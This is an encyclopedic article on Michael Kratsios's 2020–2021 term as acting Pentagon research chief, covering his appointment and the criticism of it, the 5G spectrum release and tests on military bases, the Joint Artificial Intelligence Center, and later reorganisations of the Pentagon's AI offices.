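# Michael Kratsios as Acting Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, 2020–2021

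## The post, the appointment and the dispute over his qualifications

Michael Kratsios is an American technology official who was acting Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering from 10 July 2020 to 20 January 2021. He oversaw military research and prototyping and served as the US Department of Defense's chief technology officer. He also remained Chief Technology Officer of the United States, a White House post he had held since August 2019. In his few public statements from the Pentagon, he argued for modernizing the armed forces through commercial technology, for American leadership in artificial intelligence, and for treating China's technology companies as a security threat in their own right. His ability to act on these positions depended on an office barely two years old and an appointment that was temporary from the start.

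### Why Congress created the post

Until 2018 a single under secretary was responsible for both developing and buying weapons. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2017, Congress split the job between two under secretaries from 1 February 2018, one for research and engineering and the other for acquisition and sustainment, meaning the purchase and upkeep of equipment. Congress wanted the research chief to take risks, and the legislators who settled the final text expected the holder to "have the latitude to fail, as appropriate", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021).

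Supporters of the split argued that research and procurement need different cultures. A senior congressional aide said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's Top Acquisition Job Gone, Reshaped In Defense Policy Bill* that no company puts the same person in charge of both, because research needs a tolerance for risk and procurement needs certainty about cost. Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee and pushed hardest for the split, had long held that the combined job was too large for one person, according to Washington Technology's *2017 NDAA reorganizes DOD acquisition office* (2017). He also warned that adversaries were eroding the near monopoly on advanced military technology the United States had held after the Cold War.

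Critics feared that the split would cut the link between developing a technology and buying it. Two separate offices might widen what the Pentagon called the "valley of death", the gap where promising prototypes are abandoned because no one buys them. David Berteau, a former senior acquisition official, told Breaking Defense that the department had tried the same thing in 1985. The two offices began fighting almost at once over who controlled which decisions, the deputy secretary had to make all of those decisions himself, and Congress then recombined the two roles. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Plan to Split Acquisition Duties* cited an even earlier version, which began in 1953 and lasted four years.

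Congress answered that "effective leadership and management" could close any gap. That solution depended heavily on who held the two jobs, which is one reason the choice of Kratsios drew attention.

### What the under secretary controlled

The department issued a new charter for the post on 15 July 2020, five days after Kratsios took over. The charter, the Department of Defense's *Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (USD(R&E))* (2020), gave the holder direct authority over several agencies:

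- the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research;
- the Missile Defense Agency;
- the Space Development Agency, which dates from 2019 and exists to get new military space systems into use faster;
- the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys and tests technology from commercial companies.

He had less control over the military laboratories. The charter made him their "chief steward and advocate" and required him to assess their quality and align their work with the department's priorities. He was also responsible for setting those priorities, and he inherited a list of 11 technologies. He could approve "other transaction" agreements, a flexible kind of contract, for research and prototypes.

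Kratsios had less authority over buying weapons in quantity. On the largest programmes, his office assessed the technical risks and advised the under secretary for acquisition, whose office decided at each milestone whether the programme could continue. Kratsios could therefore pay for a prototype and argue for it, but he could not order the armed services to adopt it. His authority over AI was similarly limited. He oversaw the research but had to coordinate with the department's chief information officer on getting the results to troops.

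Published figures for the money he oversaw differ by more than $40 billion. Kratsios put it at $60 billion in a 2025 questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had used the same figure when he spoke there in August 2020. The Washington Times (2020) put the budget at more than $106 billion, and Thomas (2020), in *Kratsios Steps In After Griffin Resigns as Pentagon R&D Head*, at more than $100 billion. The larger figures cover the department's whole appropriation for research, development, test and evaluation, including late engineering work on weapons the services already plan to field. The $60 billion figure most likely leaves that work out. The charter contains no totals but fits this reading, since it made the under secretary responsible for setting the investment strategy for the three earliest categories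 of the appropriation and overseeing a fourth, for prototypes.

He could not spend either sum freely. For much of the money, he could only set priorities, recommend investments and identify activities from which the department might move funds. DIU, the part of his organisation closest to the commercial technology he favoured, was also small. In *The Department of Defense Is Getting Its Innovation Act Together*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank later wrote that it had been "hobbled" by a $35 million budget and buried inside the research office before the department moved it out to report to the secretary.

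### Griffin's departure and the choice of a successor

Kratsios followed Michael Griffin, who had a very different background. Griffin had worked in the aerospace industry, led technology for the Reagan administration's missile defence programme and run NASA from 2005 to 2009. According to Thomas, the research budget grew from $74 billion to $105 billion during Griffin's two years as under secretary, with more work on space, hypersonic weapons and secure microelectronics.

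Griffin also made enemies. He backed the Space Development Agency over the objections of the Air Force secretary, Heather Wilson, who saw no clear mission for it, and then fell out with the agency's first director, who left within five months. He tried to fold the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new uses for existing weapons, into DARPA. Its director resigned after Griffin discovered that he had privately argued against the plan to congressional staff. Congress then moved the office from Griffin to the deputy secretary, which reduced the post's responsibilities before Kratsios arrived. It also blocked Griffin's attempt to end the department's standing contract with JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government.

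News broke on 23 June 2020 that Griffin and his deputy, Lisa Porter, were resigning, and both left on 10 July. They told staff in a letter that "a private-sector opportunity has presented itself to us" (quoted in Air Force Times, 2020), and they soon registered a company together. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the resignations came amid growing congressional criticism of how the two ran their office, but Thomas found no report of a specific incident that prompted them.

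Kratsios's designation took effect the same day, and the Pentagon announced it on 13 July. Mark Lewis, the office's director for modernization and a former chief scientist of the Air Force, became acting deputy under secretary, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Names Acting Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering* (2020). Lewis kept his old job. The office's two most senior officials therefore both held their posts temporarily and had other duties.

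Accounts differ on who designated Kratsios. FedScoop's *U.S. CTO Kratsios gets second job as Pentagon CTO* credited Defense Secretary Mark Esper. The Washington Times reported that Esper sought Kratsios out and that President Donald Trump designated him, and Kratsios later told the Senate that Trump had named him. The accounts naming Trump fit the law better, because only the president can install an acting official from outside the department.

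### What "acting" meant, and the cost of two jobs

A permanent under secretary needs a presidential nomination and a Senate vote, but the Vacancies Act allows a temporary substitute. The Government Accountability Office monitors compliance with the act for Congress. Its *FAQs on the Vacancies Act* explains that the vacant office's "first assistant" steps in by default, but the president may instead pick someone the Senate has already confirmed for a different post. Kratsios qualified because the Senate had confirmed him as Chief Technology Officer in August 2019. Without a nominee, an acting official may serve for 210 days from the date of the vacancy. Kratsios would have reached that limit in early February 2021, but the change of administration on 20 January ended his term about two weeks earlier.

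Trump openly liked using acting officials. "It gives me more flexibility," he said, in a remark that POGO's *The Bunker* quoted in connection with a run of Pentagon departures. The arrangement also meant less scrutiny, because senators had examined Kratsios for a White House advisory job but never held a hearing on whether he should run military research.

By keeping his White House job, Kratsios could promote the same technologies from both the White House and the Pentagon. He had led the national strategies for AI, 5G and quantum technology, David Shepardson of Reuters reported, and all three were on the Pentagon's own priority list. He also had access to the president's staff and to civilian agencies, which an ordinary under secretary would have had to approach from outside.

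Holding both jobs divided his attention. Thomas called the Pentagon appointment "part-time" and observed that the portfolio had tested experienced administrators who did nothing else. The questionnaire Kratsios filled in for the Senate Commerce Committee includes twelve press items from his months at the Pentagon. Four concern defence programmes: small drones, 5G tests (twice) and a hypersonics project with Australia. Most of the others deal with White House business, such as civilian research institutes and an executive order on AI. The form asked for statements relevant to a White House position, which skews the count towards that work, but he was plainly still doing his White House job.

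The two jobs could also conflict. In 2020 the Pentagon was opposing the Federal Communications Commission's decision to grant radio spectrum to the 5G company Ligado Networks, because it believed Ligado's signals could disrupt GPS. Kratsios spoke for the White House's effort to roll out 5G quickly and now held a senior post in the department that objected.

### The dispute over his qualifications

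Kratsios was 33 and had never worked in defence. He had graduated from Princeton in 2008 with a degree in politics, worked briefly as an analyst, and then spent about seven years at Peter Thiel's investment firms, finally as chief of staff at Thiel Capital, before joining the White House in 2017.

Air & Space Forces Magazine contrasted Griffin's doctorate and five master's degrees with Kratsios's single bachelor's degree and noted that Kratsios had no formal scientific or technical training. Defense One's *Peter Thiel's New Man In The Defense Department* added that he would have fewer academic credentials than most of the programme managers beneath him. A former senior technology adviser to both the White House and the Pentagon told the outlet that Kratsios was a "weird pick".

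The complaint also concerned Kratsios's ties to Thiel, who had co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, backed the weapons maker Anduril and supported Trump's 2016 campaign. Both companies were winning more Pentagon work, and Kratsios would now oversee offices meant to bring in such firms. The same former official told Defense One that the overlap need not cause concern, since the department had spent years trying to get closer to the technology industry. But the official worried that Kratsios, as Thiel's protégé, might not win over anyone outside "the Peter Thiel portion of Silicon Valley". Thiel had quarrelled with much of Silicon Valley and had attacked Google as too accommodating to China.

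Esper said publicly that he wanted someone with experience of new technologies and of "working closely with a wide range of industry partners". This did not address the critics' question, but it fairly described part of the job, since the charter requires the under secretary to lower barriers for commercial technology and to court companies that do not usually sell to the military. It did not cover the technical risk assessments or the advice on major weapons programmes, for which Kratsios had to rely on Lewis and the staff.

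Some of his defenders had technical standing. Jason Matheny, who had directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research arm and then ran CSET, called him "one of the most talented public servants I've worked with" in The Washington Times. Matheny's praise counts for more than that of Larry Kudlow, a White House colleague who also praised Kratsios in the article. The department later gave Kratsios its Distinguished Public Service Medal, according to its *Michael J.K. Kratsios*, but a department's award to its own departing official is weak evidence of how well he did.

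### Scale AI and the return to the White House

The question of whose interests he served came up again after he left. A financial disclosure in ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios* shows that he became managing director of Scale AI in March 2021, at most ten weeks after he left a post overseeing the Pentagon's AI research. Scale prepares the data that companies use to train AI systems. Its customers included the US military, and Thiel's Founders Fund was an investor. Fortune (2024) drew this link when it mapped Thiel's network around the incoming administration. Scale announced the hire on 1 June 2021, and AIwire's *Former US CTO Michael Kratsios Joins Scale AI* (2021) reported it and listed his White House achievements in AI. In 2022 he also sat on the board of managers of Improbable's US defence business.

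Kratsios joined Trump's transition team in November 2024 to handle technology policy. Trump then chose him as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president and coordinates federal research. The objection to his qualifications was raised again, since no previous nominee for that job had lacked a doctorate. Senators also asked how Scale treated the contract workers who label its data, and he told the Senate Commerce Committee in writing that he "was not involved" in that part of the business. The Senate confirmed him in March 2025 by 74 votes to 25. His *Public Financial Disclosure Report (OGE Form 278e)* for 2026 shows him still in the post (Kratsios, 2026).

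The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government appointments, makes the critics' case most fully in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). The report traces Kratsios's path from Thiel to the White House, the Pentagon, Scale and back to the White House. It also lists Scale's lobbying spending while he worked there: $340,000 in 2021, $1.17 million in 2022 and $860,000 in each of the next two years, much of it on AI provisions in the annual defence authorization act. The group says Scale has won seven Defense Department contracts worth a total of $12.3 million since Trump returned to office. It also objects to the president's science council, which Kratsios co-chairs and which consists almost entirely of technology executives and investors.

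These facts show that Kratsios moved easily between government and a company that sold to it, and that the company worked hard to shape defence spending. They do not show favouritism. The Revolving Door Project cites no decision he made in office to benefit Scale or Thiel's companies, the contracts are small by Pentagon standards, and the White House science office does not award them.

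## Modernization through commercial technology and testing on bases

On 13 August 2020, a month after taking over, Kratsios gave his first public speech in the post, a pre-recorded talk at CSET followed by a conversation with Matheny. For Kratsios, modernization meant bringing in technology that companies were already developing for civilian customers, and using the Pentagon's land, money and legal powers to develop it faster. CSET's *U.S. Tech Leadership in an Era of Competition* lists his three aims: to use the department's "unique authorities" to test new technology, to rethink federal research and work more closely with the private sector, and to cooperate with allies to make research more varied and equipment more compatible.

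Kratsios put testing first, and MeriTalk reported that his "first mission" was to help the department's researchers innovate "at a scale and scope unattainable by the private sector". A military base has its own land, staff and facilities, so a company can test a new system there without first negotiating with a city. He called this "sandboxing", and Knight (2020) used the idea in the headline of an article about the speech, *A Plan to Turn Military Bases Into 'Sandboxes' for 5G*.

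Kratsios credited large defence contractors with building powerful weapons but argued that more and more innovation came from "small startups and academic labs". He promised to remove regulatory barriers so that companies of any size could sell to the department, and he cited DIU as the model. He also hoped to bring technologists into government for short periods through fellowships and DIU.

### Eleven priorities and one road map

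Kratsios concentrated on AI and 5G and barely mentioned missile defence and hypersonic weapons, Griffin's usual subjects, according to an Inside Defense report that CSET republished. This was mostly a change of emphasis, because he kept all 11 of Griffin's modernization priorities.

*Defense Technology Strategy* (2020), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), supports Kratsios's turn to commercial technology. According to the report, the Pentagon paid for about half of all American research and development in the 1960s but only about a tenth by 2020. Its share of the world total fell from 36% in 1960 to 3.7% in 2016. CNAS concluded that the department could no longer steer technology as it once had, and that its top priority should be adapting digital technology from the private sector for military use. CNAS ranked hypersonic missiles and other purely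 military technologies second because it expected them to progress more slowly. It thought quantum computing, which Kratsios had named among the "industries of the future", was unlikely to succeed and recommended only a small investment in it as a hedge.

CNAS was much less satisfied with how the Pentagon chose its priorities. Griffin had changed his list about four times in just over two years. Esper put AI first, a budget review under Esper put nuclear modernization first, and Lewis put microelectronics first. CNAS called the result "chaotic, confusing, and counterproductive", since research programmes need steady funding for years, and cited Kratsios's speech as the latest example. The criticism fits him poorly, because he named microelectronics, 5G, hypersonics and AI, and the first three match the order Lewis had given in June. But CNAS also wanted a published method for deciding which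 technologies matter most, and keeping an inherited list of 11 did not provide one.

Kratsios was more concerned with how the priorities fitted together. He told the CSET audience that he wanted to give the department's research organisations a "north star road map", Defense News reported. A director for each technology was already drafting a separate road map, and Kratsios wanted his office to connect them. He gave the example of a hypersonic missile, which depends on many other technologies that different teams develop. The office would also settle disagreements between organisations and stop laboratories from duplicating research. He drew the idea from his White House work, where he had seen the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department both fund AI research. His authority over the service laboratories was limited, so the plan depended on their cooperation.

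### Opening military spectrum to 5G

5G was the main test of these ideas during his tenure. 5G networks work best on mid-band radio frequencies, which carry signals farther than the very high frequencies then available to most American networks. The United States had fewer mid-band frequencies to offer than other countries because its military held so many, according to a congressional report cited in PBS's *Pentagon offers military airwaves for 5G wireless networks*.

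On 10 August 2020, three days before the CSET speech, the White House announced that the Pentagon would open 100 megahertz of this spectrum, from 3450 to 3550 MHz, to commercial 5G. Military radars used the band for air defence, missile and gunfire control, and air traffic control. In *Department of Defense Statement on Mid-Band Spectrum*, Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that White House and Pentagon officials met in mid-April, formed a joint team, and took 15 weeks to work out how companies and the military could share the band. Deasy said the Pentagon contributed 180 specialists in ships, aircraft, ground forces and electronic warfare, and the White House science office added outside experts.

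Kratsios called the spectrum-sharing effort the "fastest transfer of federal spectrum to commercial use in history", Breaking Defense reported. Such transfers had usually taken six years or more. But the 15 weeks covered only the study. Officials planned an auction for December 2021 and commercial use from mid-2022, which would make the whole process a little over two years. The team also had a head start, since a study Congress ordered in 2018 had already shown sharing was feasible.

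When Breaking Defense asked how the military could give up so much spectrum so quickly without disrupting training and operations, an official cited the earlier studies and similar work on the neighbouring band. Companies would be able to use the spectrum in most places, and the military would share it at certain sites. Officials still had to negotiate many of those arrangements.

Kratsios deserves his share of the credit mostly for his work at the White House. Deasy said Esper led the effort with the White House science office and the National Economic Council. Kratsios was at the Pentagon for only about the last three of the 15 weeks, and he spoke to reporters as Chief Technology Officer of the United States.

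### The base tests

In October 2020 Kratsios announced $600 million for 15 contractors to test 5G at five bases. Several contractors worked at more than one base. The Department of Defense's *DOD Announces $600 Million for 5G Experimentation and Testing at Five Installations* described the programme as the world's largest full-scale test of dual-use (civilian and military) 5G.

| Base | Planned test | Contractors |
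|---|---|---|
| Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | Training and mission planning with augmented and virtual reality | 4 |
| Naval Base San Diego, California | A "smart warehouse" that tracks supplies moving between shore and ships | 4 |
| Marine Corps Logistics Base Albany, Georgia | A smart warehouse for storing and maintaining vehicles | 4 |
| Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada | Mobile command centres for air operations, connected by 5G | 1 |
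| Hill Air Force Base, Utah | Sharing frequencies between airborne radars and 5G networks | 6 |

The Hill test followed on from the spectrum release, covering 3100 to 3450 MHz, the band just below the one the Pentagon had agreed to open. An official had told Breaking Defense that military needs became much harder to work around at lower frequencies, so companies could expect more spectrum there only if engineers found a reliable way to share it.

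Kratsios argued that companies could work faster on a base than in a city, where they had to negotiate with state and local officials, get permits to put equipment on poles, and pay for antennas. He told reporters that the Pentagon already had the staff, the sites and the "regulatory green light" (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Kicks Off World's Largest Dual-Use 5G Testing Effort*).

The argument and the programme came from his predecessors. Griffin had made the same point about local permits in August 2019, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Eyes Commercial 5G Experiments on Military Bases*. Griffin's deputy, Lisa Porter, announced the tests that October, according to FedScoop's *DOD teases plans for 5G testbeds on military bases*. The department named four of the five bases the same month and added Nellis in May 2020. Before Kratsios arrived, it had also invited bids for the first round and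 chosen seven more bases for a second. His office awarded the first contracts, started seeking bids for the second round, and in December 2020 issued the 5G strategy implementation plan that Congress had required a year earlier.

The programme was also slower than its designers had hoped. In 2019 officials wanted contracts in early 2020 and work under way as early as April, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The awards came about six months after that April date. Companies testing on a base don't have to wait for a city permit, but they still depend on Pentagon contracting and the federal budget. Bloomberg Government had reported in 2019 that the tests could be delayed if Congress failed to pass that year's defence spending bill.

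### What the tests achieved

The best-documented success is the warehouse at Albany, where fibre-optic cable had proved costly and Wi-Fi unreliable. Federated Wireless, a shared-spectrum company, built a private 5G network there. The warehouse was still a 200,000-square-foot test site when Navy technology leaders toured it in April 2023, according to *NIWC Atlantic Leaders Tour 5G Smart Warehouse at MCLB Albany* (Ghiringhelli, 2023). In August 2024 the Pentagon's chief information officer judged the system a success, and the department passed it to the Navy, which oversees the Marine Corps. According to the trade site TeckNexus, the network went live in November 2024, four years after the first awards.

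The new technology cut processing times at some facilities from hours to minutes and ended audits that used to take months, according to the Department of Defense's *U.S. military gets "smart" on warehouses*. Private LTE & 5G's *Marine Corps Modernizes Logistics with Private 5G Network at Albany Base* reports that goods moved 65% faster and labour costs fell by 55%. These figures most likely come from the contractor, so the Marine Corps' agreement to pay just over $6 million for another 42 months of support is stronger evidence.

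The other tests are much harder to judge. The main review is the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Progress in Implementing Secure Fifth-Generation Wireless Communications Technologies* (2025). By then the programme had grown to 14 bases, and Albany was the only test the auditors could identify as a success that the department had put into use. Officials gave the auditors no timelines or milestones for the tests still running and no summary of lessons from those the department had ended.

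The auditors traced much of the problem to the December 2020 plan. None of its 17 parts had a timeline or milestones, and 13 also had no assigned responsibilities and no method for measuring progress. The plan did assign responsibilities for the base tests and explain how to evaluate them. Kratsios had promised road maps, and his office issued this one about five weeks before he left. His successors share the blame because nobody updated the plan in nearly five years. The research office did not respond to the auditors' recommendations.

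### Whether startups could modernize the military

The 5G tests support Kratsios's case for commercial technology better than his case for startups. AT&T worked at three of the five bases, and Nokia, Ericsson, General Dynamics, Deloitte and KPMG also won contracts. So did a few small wireless companies, including Federated Wireless, which later had the clearest success. More than 100 companies were taking part by January 2021, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *DOD's Inaugural Foray Into 5G Experimentation on Track* (2021), though taking part in a test is far from selling equipment to the armed services in quantity. The programme's director, Joseph Evans, hoped to bring more startups into the second round.

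Kratsios himself made a similar point in September 2024, when he was at Scale AI. On a panel published as Statecraft's *How to Rebuild the Arsenal of Democracy*, he warned that newcomers to the defence business were wrong to expect "a lot of winners". He said the Pentagon's small-business programmes funded a great many companies, but the number that won substantial contracts was "still very low".

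His fellow panellist Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril and a partner at Founders Fund, blamed the government's reluctance to choose between companies. He argued that it divided its money into "thousands of tiny little pots", none big enough to get a product into production. Most purchasing money still went to five large contractors. Stephens wanted newer technology companies to win about half of the major weapons programmes within ten years. As a sign of progress, he cited an Air Force contract for autonomous fighter aircraft that Anduril and General Atomics had won over Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. Both men worked for companies that sold to the Pentagon and stood to gain if it made fewer, larger bets on newer firms.

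In his 2020 speech, Kratsios promised to make it easier for small companies to get a first defense contract. In 2024 he said that companies with a first contract could not get a large one, a problem the speech had not addressed. As acting under secretary, he had little power over whether companies got those larger contracts.

Startups and commercial companies also still had difficulty working with the department. An opening statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-309*, held in early 2025, said government requirements made it "nearly impossible" for them to do so. DIU gained influence after Kratsios left, and Beck told the House Armed Services Committee that it was the department's lead office for expanding the use of commercial technology. Emil Michael (2026), who now holds Kratsios's old post, told the same committee that the office's job was not "to admire small-scale pilot programs"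 but to get working technology to troops quickly and in quantity. Kratsios had praised pilot programmes in 2020, although he had also spoken of "scaling" the results.

### The 2026 national strategy

Many of the same ideas are in the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which the White House published in August. According to *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026), it was the first White House document with that title since 1995. As director of the White House science office, Kratsios was required by law to submit such a strategy to Congress, so he was officially responsible for it, though the published text does not identify who wrote which parts. He also promoted it publicly, saying that it would focus more American research on military needs, homeland defence and economic security.

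The strategy calls for agencies to make more use of legal waivers when they test technology, open federal research facilities to small companies, and coordinate their work to avoid duplication. All three proposals resemble what Kratsios wanted at the Pentagon in 2020. The strategy goes further on the problem he described in 2024 by favouring contracts in which several companies compete, the government pays a fixed price for each milestone, and only the best performers continue. Such contracts would give agencies a regular way to choose the strongest companies.

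The 2026 strategy also leaves more of the later work to companies. In 2020 Kratsios used public money to test 5G on a scale he thought private companies could not match. The strategy lists advanced communications networks as an example of a technology for which the government might mainly be a customer after the early research.

The strategy covers 14 technology areas, three more than were on the list Kratsios inherited in 2020, so it does little to answer CNAS's complaint that the government cannot afford to pursue everything. It does rank some military goals above others, with undersea warfare, space, and AI and autonomy at the top. The White House science office and the National Security Council still have to coordinate more detailed plans for each technology. MeriTalk noted that the strategy sets no deadline for those plans. Auditors also found a lack of dates to be among the main faults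 of the 2020 plan for 5G.

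## Artificial intelligence and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

AI was one of Kratsios's top priorities, but he did not run the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon office best known for it. He oversaw research and prototypes. The JAIC, which the department set up in 2018 to get working AI into military use faster, reported to Dana Deasy, the chief information officer.

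### What the JAIC did

A June 2018 memo put the JAIC under the chief information officer and had it coordinate all Pentagon AI projects worth more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The centre also ran projects on problems the services shared, such as equipment maintenance, disaster relief and administration. By September 2020 it had more than 200 staff. Its budget had tripled in a year, from $89 million to $268 million, as Deasy said in *DOD CIO Remarks at DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*.

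By then, the JAIC had delivered mostly useful but unglamorous tools. Army special operations mechanics used its software to predict engine trouble in Black Hawk helicopters. Another program checked thousands of administrative documents for errors and compliance. During the pandemic, the centre and several companies built Project Salus in a matter of weeks, and it helped the National Guard manage supply chains and panic buying. The JAIC was also working on a shared platform for AI developers across the department and on software to help front-line commanders make decisions faster.

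Deasy placed DARPA, DIU and the research office at the "front end" of AI development, and the JAIC closer to the troops. Kratsios's official biography, which CSET published for his August 2020 speech, fits that division because it does not list the JAIC among the organisations he oversaw.

The most striking AI result from his side of the department that summer came in a DARPA contest, where an AI system beat an experienced Air Force pilot in simulated F-16 dogfights. Esper cited the victory in *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*. DARPA had planned the contest before Kratsios arrived and did not expect to try the technology in full-scale aircraft until 2024. Kratsios himself mainly planned to coordinate AI work through one of the technology road maps he wanted his office to connect.

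Kratsios has credited the JAIC to the former Pentagon official Gregory Allen rather than to himself. When Allen interviewed him at a 2025 event, which CSIS published as *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), Kratsios said that the JAIC and its successor "all started because of this guy here". He was being gracious, but Allen's account also suggests that Kratsios was not closely involved. Allen recalled that Kratsios took an interest in his work "from time to time" from the White House.

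### The September 2020 symposium

Kratsios discussed AI with the JAIC's acting director, Nand Mulchandani, at the Pentagon's first AI symposium, a two-day online event. The Simons Center's *CTO speaks of "whole-of-government commitment" to AI* dates the conversation to 10 September, but it almost certainly took place on the 9th. JAIC's *Making AI Real* (2020) lists it among the first day's events, and MeriTalk's *JAIC Taking Ethical AI Mission Overseas, DoD CIO Says* dates Deasy's speech, which opened the second day, to the 10th.

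Much of what Kratsios presented was White House policy from the American AI Initiative, which Trump had launched by executive order in February 2019. He told Mulchandani that the next breakthroughs in AI had to happen in the United States, which required "a whole-of-government commitment". This meant coordinating the Pentagon's research with that of civilian agencies. In a 2020 interview with Wang in *Adapting to AI*, he named DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health as the agencies involved.

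Kratsios described the national AI strategy as having four parts: research, workforce, removing barriers and working with allies (Potomac Officers Club, *DoD's Michael Kratsios Discusses Importance of Allies, Partnerships to National AI Strategy*).

Kratsios wanted a larger research effort, with enough coordination that agencies would use the results. He told Wang that the government had already doubled its investment in AI research. This was probably an overstatement, since Wang had asked about a proposed budget, and in 2025 Kratsios said only that Trump had announced a doubling.

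**Workforce.** At the symposium, he spoke of grants and fellowships to keep up the supply of AI scientists. In his interview with Wang, he pointed out that 65% of Americans had no college degree and argued for retraining them through company-led apprenticeships. The JAIC was largely responsible for training the Pentagon's own staff and was about to help launch a six-week pilot course for more than 80 purchasing officials.

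Kratsios wanted to lift restrictions on what he called "technologies born in captivity", such as drones, autonomous vehicles and nuclear power. The phrase describes technologies that enter a field the government already regulates closely. A company needs a regulator's approval to fly a drone over a city, for example, but not to release a phone app. Kratsios had made the same complaint to Wang about drones, driverless cars and AI tools for medical diagnosis. These rules are mostly civilian, and neither he nor the JAIC could change them from the Pentagon, but he could offer companies a way around some of them by letting them test on military bases.

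Kratsios wanted Western countries to offer alternatives to the AI that adversaries were using. He had told Wang that the United States should work with like-minded countries so that AI reflected "Western values", and he had pursued this through the OECD, the G7 and the G20. By 2025 he was emphasizing sales more, and he told an audience at CSIS that everyone in the world should be using American AI.

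The JAIC handled much of the military side of this cooperation. A week after the symposium, it held the first meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum on the responsible military use of AI. According to the JAIC, participants included Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia and Finland. The forum had 16 members when it held its eleventh meeting in June 2025, according to the JAIC's successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025).

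### Ethics and the limits of military AI

Kratsios also spoke about the ethical use of AI at the symposium, but the Simons Center gives no details. He said more to Wang when discussing civilian AI as the White House's technology chief. He wanted Americans to trust that AI was "fair, unbiased, safe, and secure". He called fairness "very tricky" to measure and suggested approaching it through explainability, the ability to see why a system reached a decision. He said this was not yet feasible but that the government was funding research at DARPA to make it so. Kratsios therefore saw AI ethics largely as a research problem, though he also said that technical analysts needed policy experts to write good rules for AI.

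In February 2020 the Pentagon had adopted its own principles, committing itself to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability bears most directly on failures, because it requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Esper told the symposium that the U.S. military was the first in the world to adopt such principles. He also said that AI's role in the use of lethal force was to support human decision-makers, "not replace them". The JAIC was leading the work to turn the principles into standard procedures.

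Ethics was more prominent in the Pentagon's AI strategy than in the national one Kratsios presented. Cronk (2019) reported in *DOD Takes Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* that the Pentagon's 2019 strategy made "military ethics and AI safety" one of its five main points. The national strategy had no separate part for ethics, although Kratsios addressed trustworthy AI through regulation and shared values through work with allies.

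The published summaries of his conversation with Mulchandani do not mention AI failures, autonomous weapons or limits on military use, and he did not discuss these topics with Wang. These omissions do not show what he thought about them, because the summaries are only a few paragraphs long, Wang asked mostly about civilian policy, and putting the Pentagon's principles into practice was the JAIC's job.

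At a conference in October 2020, according to MeriTalk, Mulchandani called AI "brittle and very early-stage technology", meaning that it could easily break down in conditions its designers had not planned for. He added that the military had no such systems on its weapons.

In later statements, Kratsios was clearer about adopting AI quickly than about limiting its military use. At his 2025 confirmation hearing, he said it would be a shame if the United States led in large language models but did not get them to its troops, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. That July, he told the CSIS audience that fear of "hypothetical risks" had driven almost all of the Biden administration's AI policy, and he called its rules on testing models before release arbitrary. Those remarks concerned government regulation of AI companies, so they do not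 show what limits he would accept on military use.

### The 2021 defence act

Congress gave the JAIC more power less than three weeks before Kratsios left the Pentagon. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021 became law on 1 January 2021 over Trump's veto. Under the act, the JAIC's director would report to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second most senior official, instead of the chief information officer, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021). The director also gained authority over acquisition decisions, as Klare (2021) noted in *U.S. Emerging Technologies Gain Support*.

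Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, saw the change as part of a bipartisan push to speed up the "weaponization" of new technologies. The act did promote armed drones and other autonomous systems, but it also required the Pentagon to find at least five uses for existing AI in its own management, such as auditing and personnel. It gave the secretary 180 days to assess whether the department could ensure that the AI it bought was ethically and responsibly developed, and it created a board of outside advisers for the JAIC.

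Kratsios appears to have taken no public position on the JAIC's move. The act did not put the centre under his office, though it gave the under secretary for research and engineering a seat on an optional steering committee for emerging technology. It had a larger effect on the White House science office, where he also worked. The act required that office to set up a National AI Initiative Office to coordinate AI research across civilian agencies, the military and the intelligence services, which was close to the "whole-of-government" effort he had called for.

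### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

The JAIC reported directly to the deputy secretary only briefly. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO, which took over the JAIC's work and combined it with the department's work on data and digital services. The new office also reported directly to the deputy secretary. Hicks later said she had wanted its chief to be "empowered".

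In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, Kratsios's old post. The order came about three weeks after the White House published its AI Action Plan, which Kratsios had helped to write, and the CDAO said the move directly implemented the plan's call for faster adoption of AI. The reorganisation gave his successor, Emil Michael, the authority over AI adoption that Kratsios had lacked in 2020, although none of this shows that Kratsios asked for it.

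The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, said it would signal to the military that AI was not a priority. Supporters replied that a single chain of command would carry AI "from laboratory to battlefield". DIU's history partly supports the critics, since senior defence officials reportedly said that DIU had lost influence by reporting to the research office.

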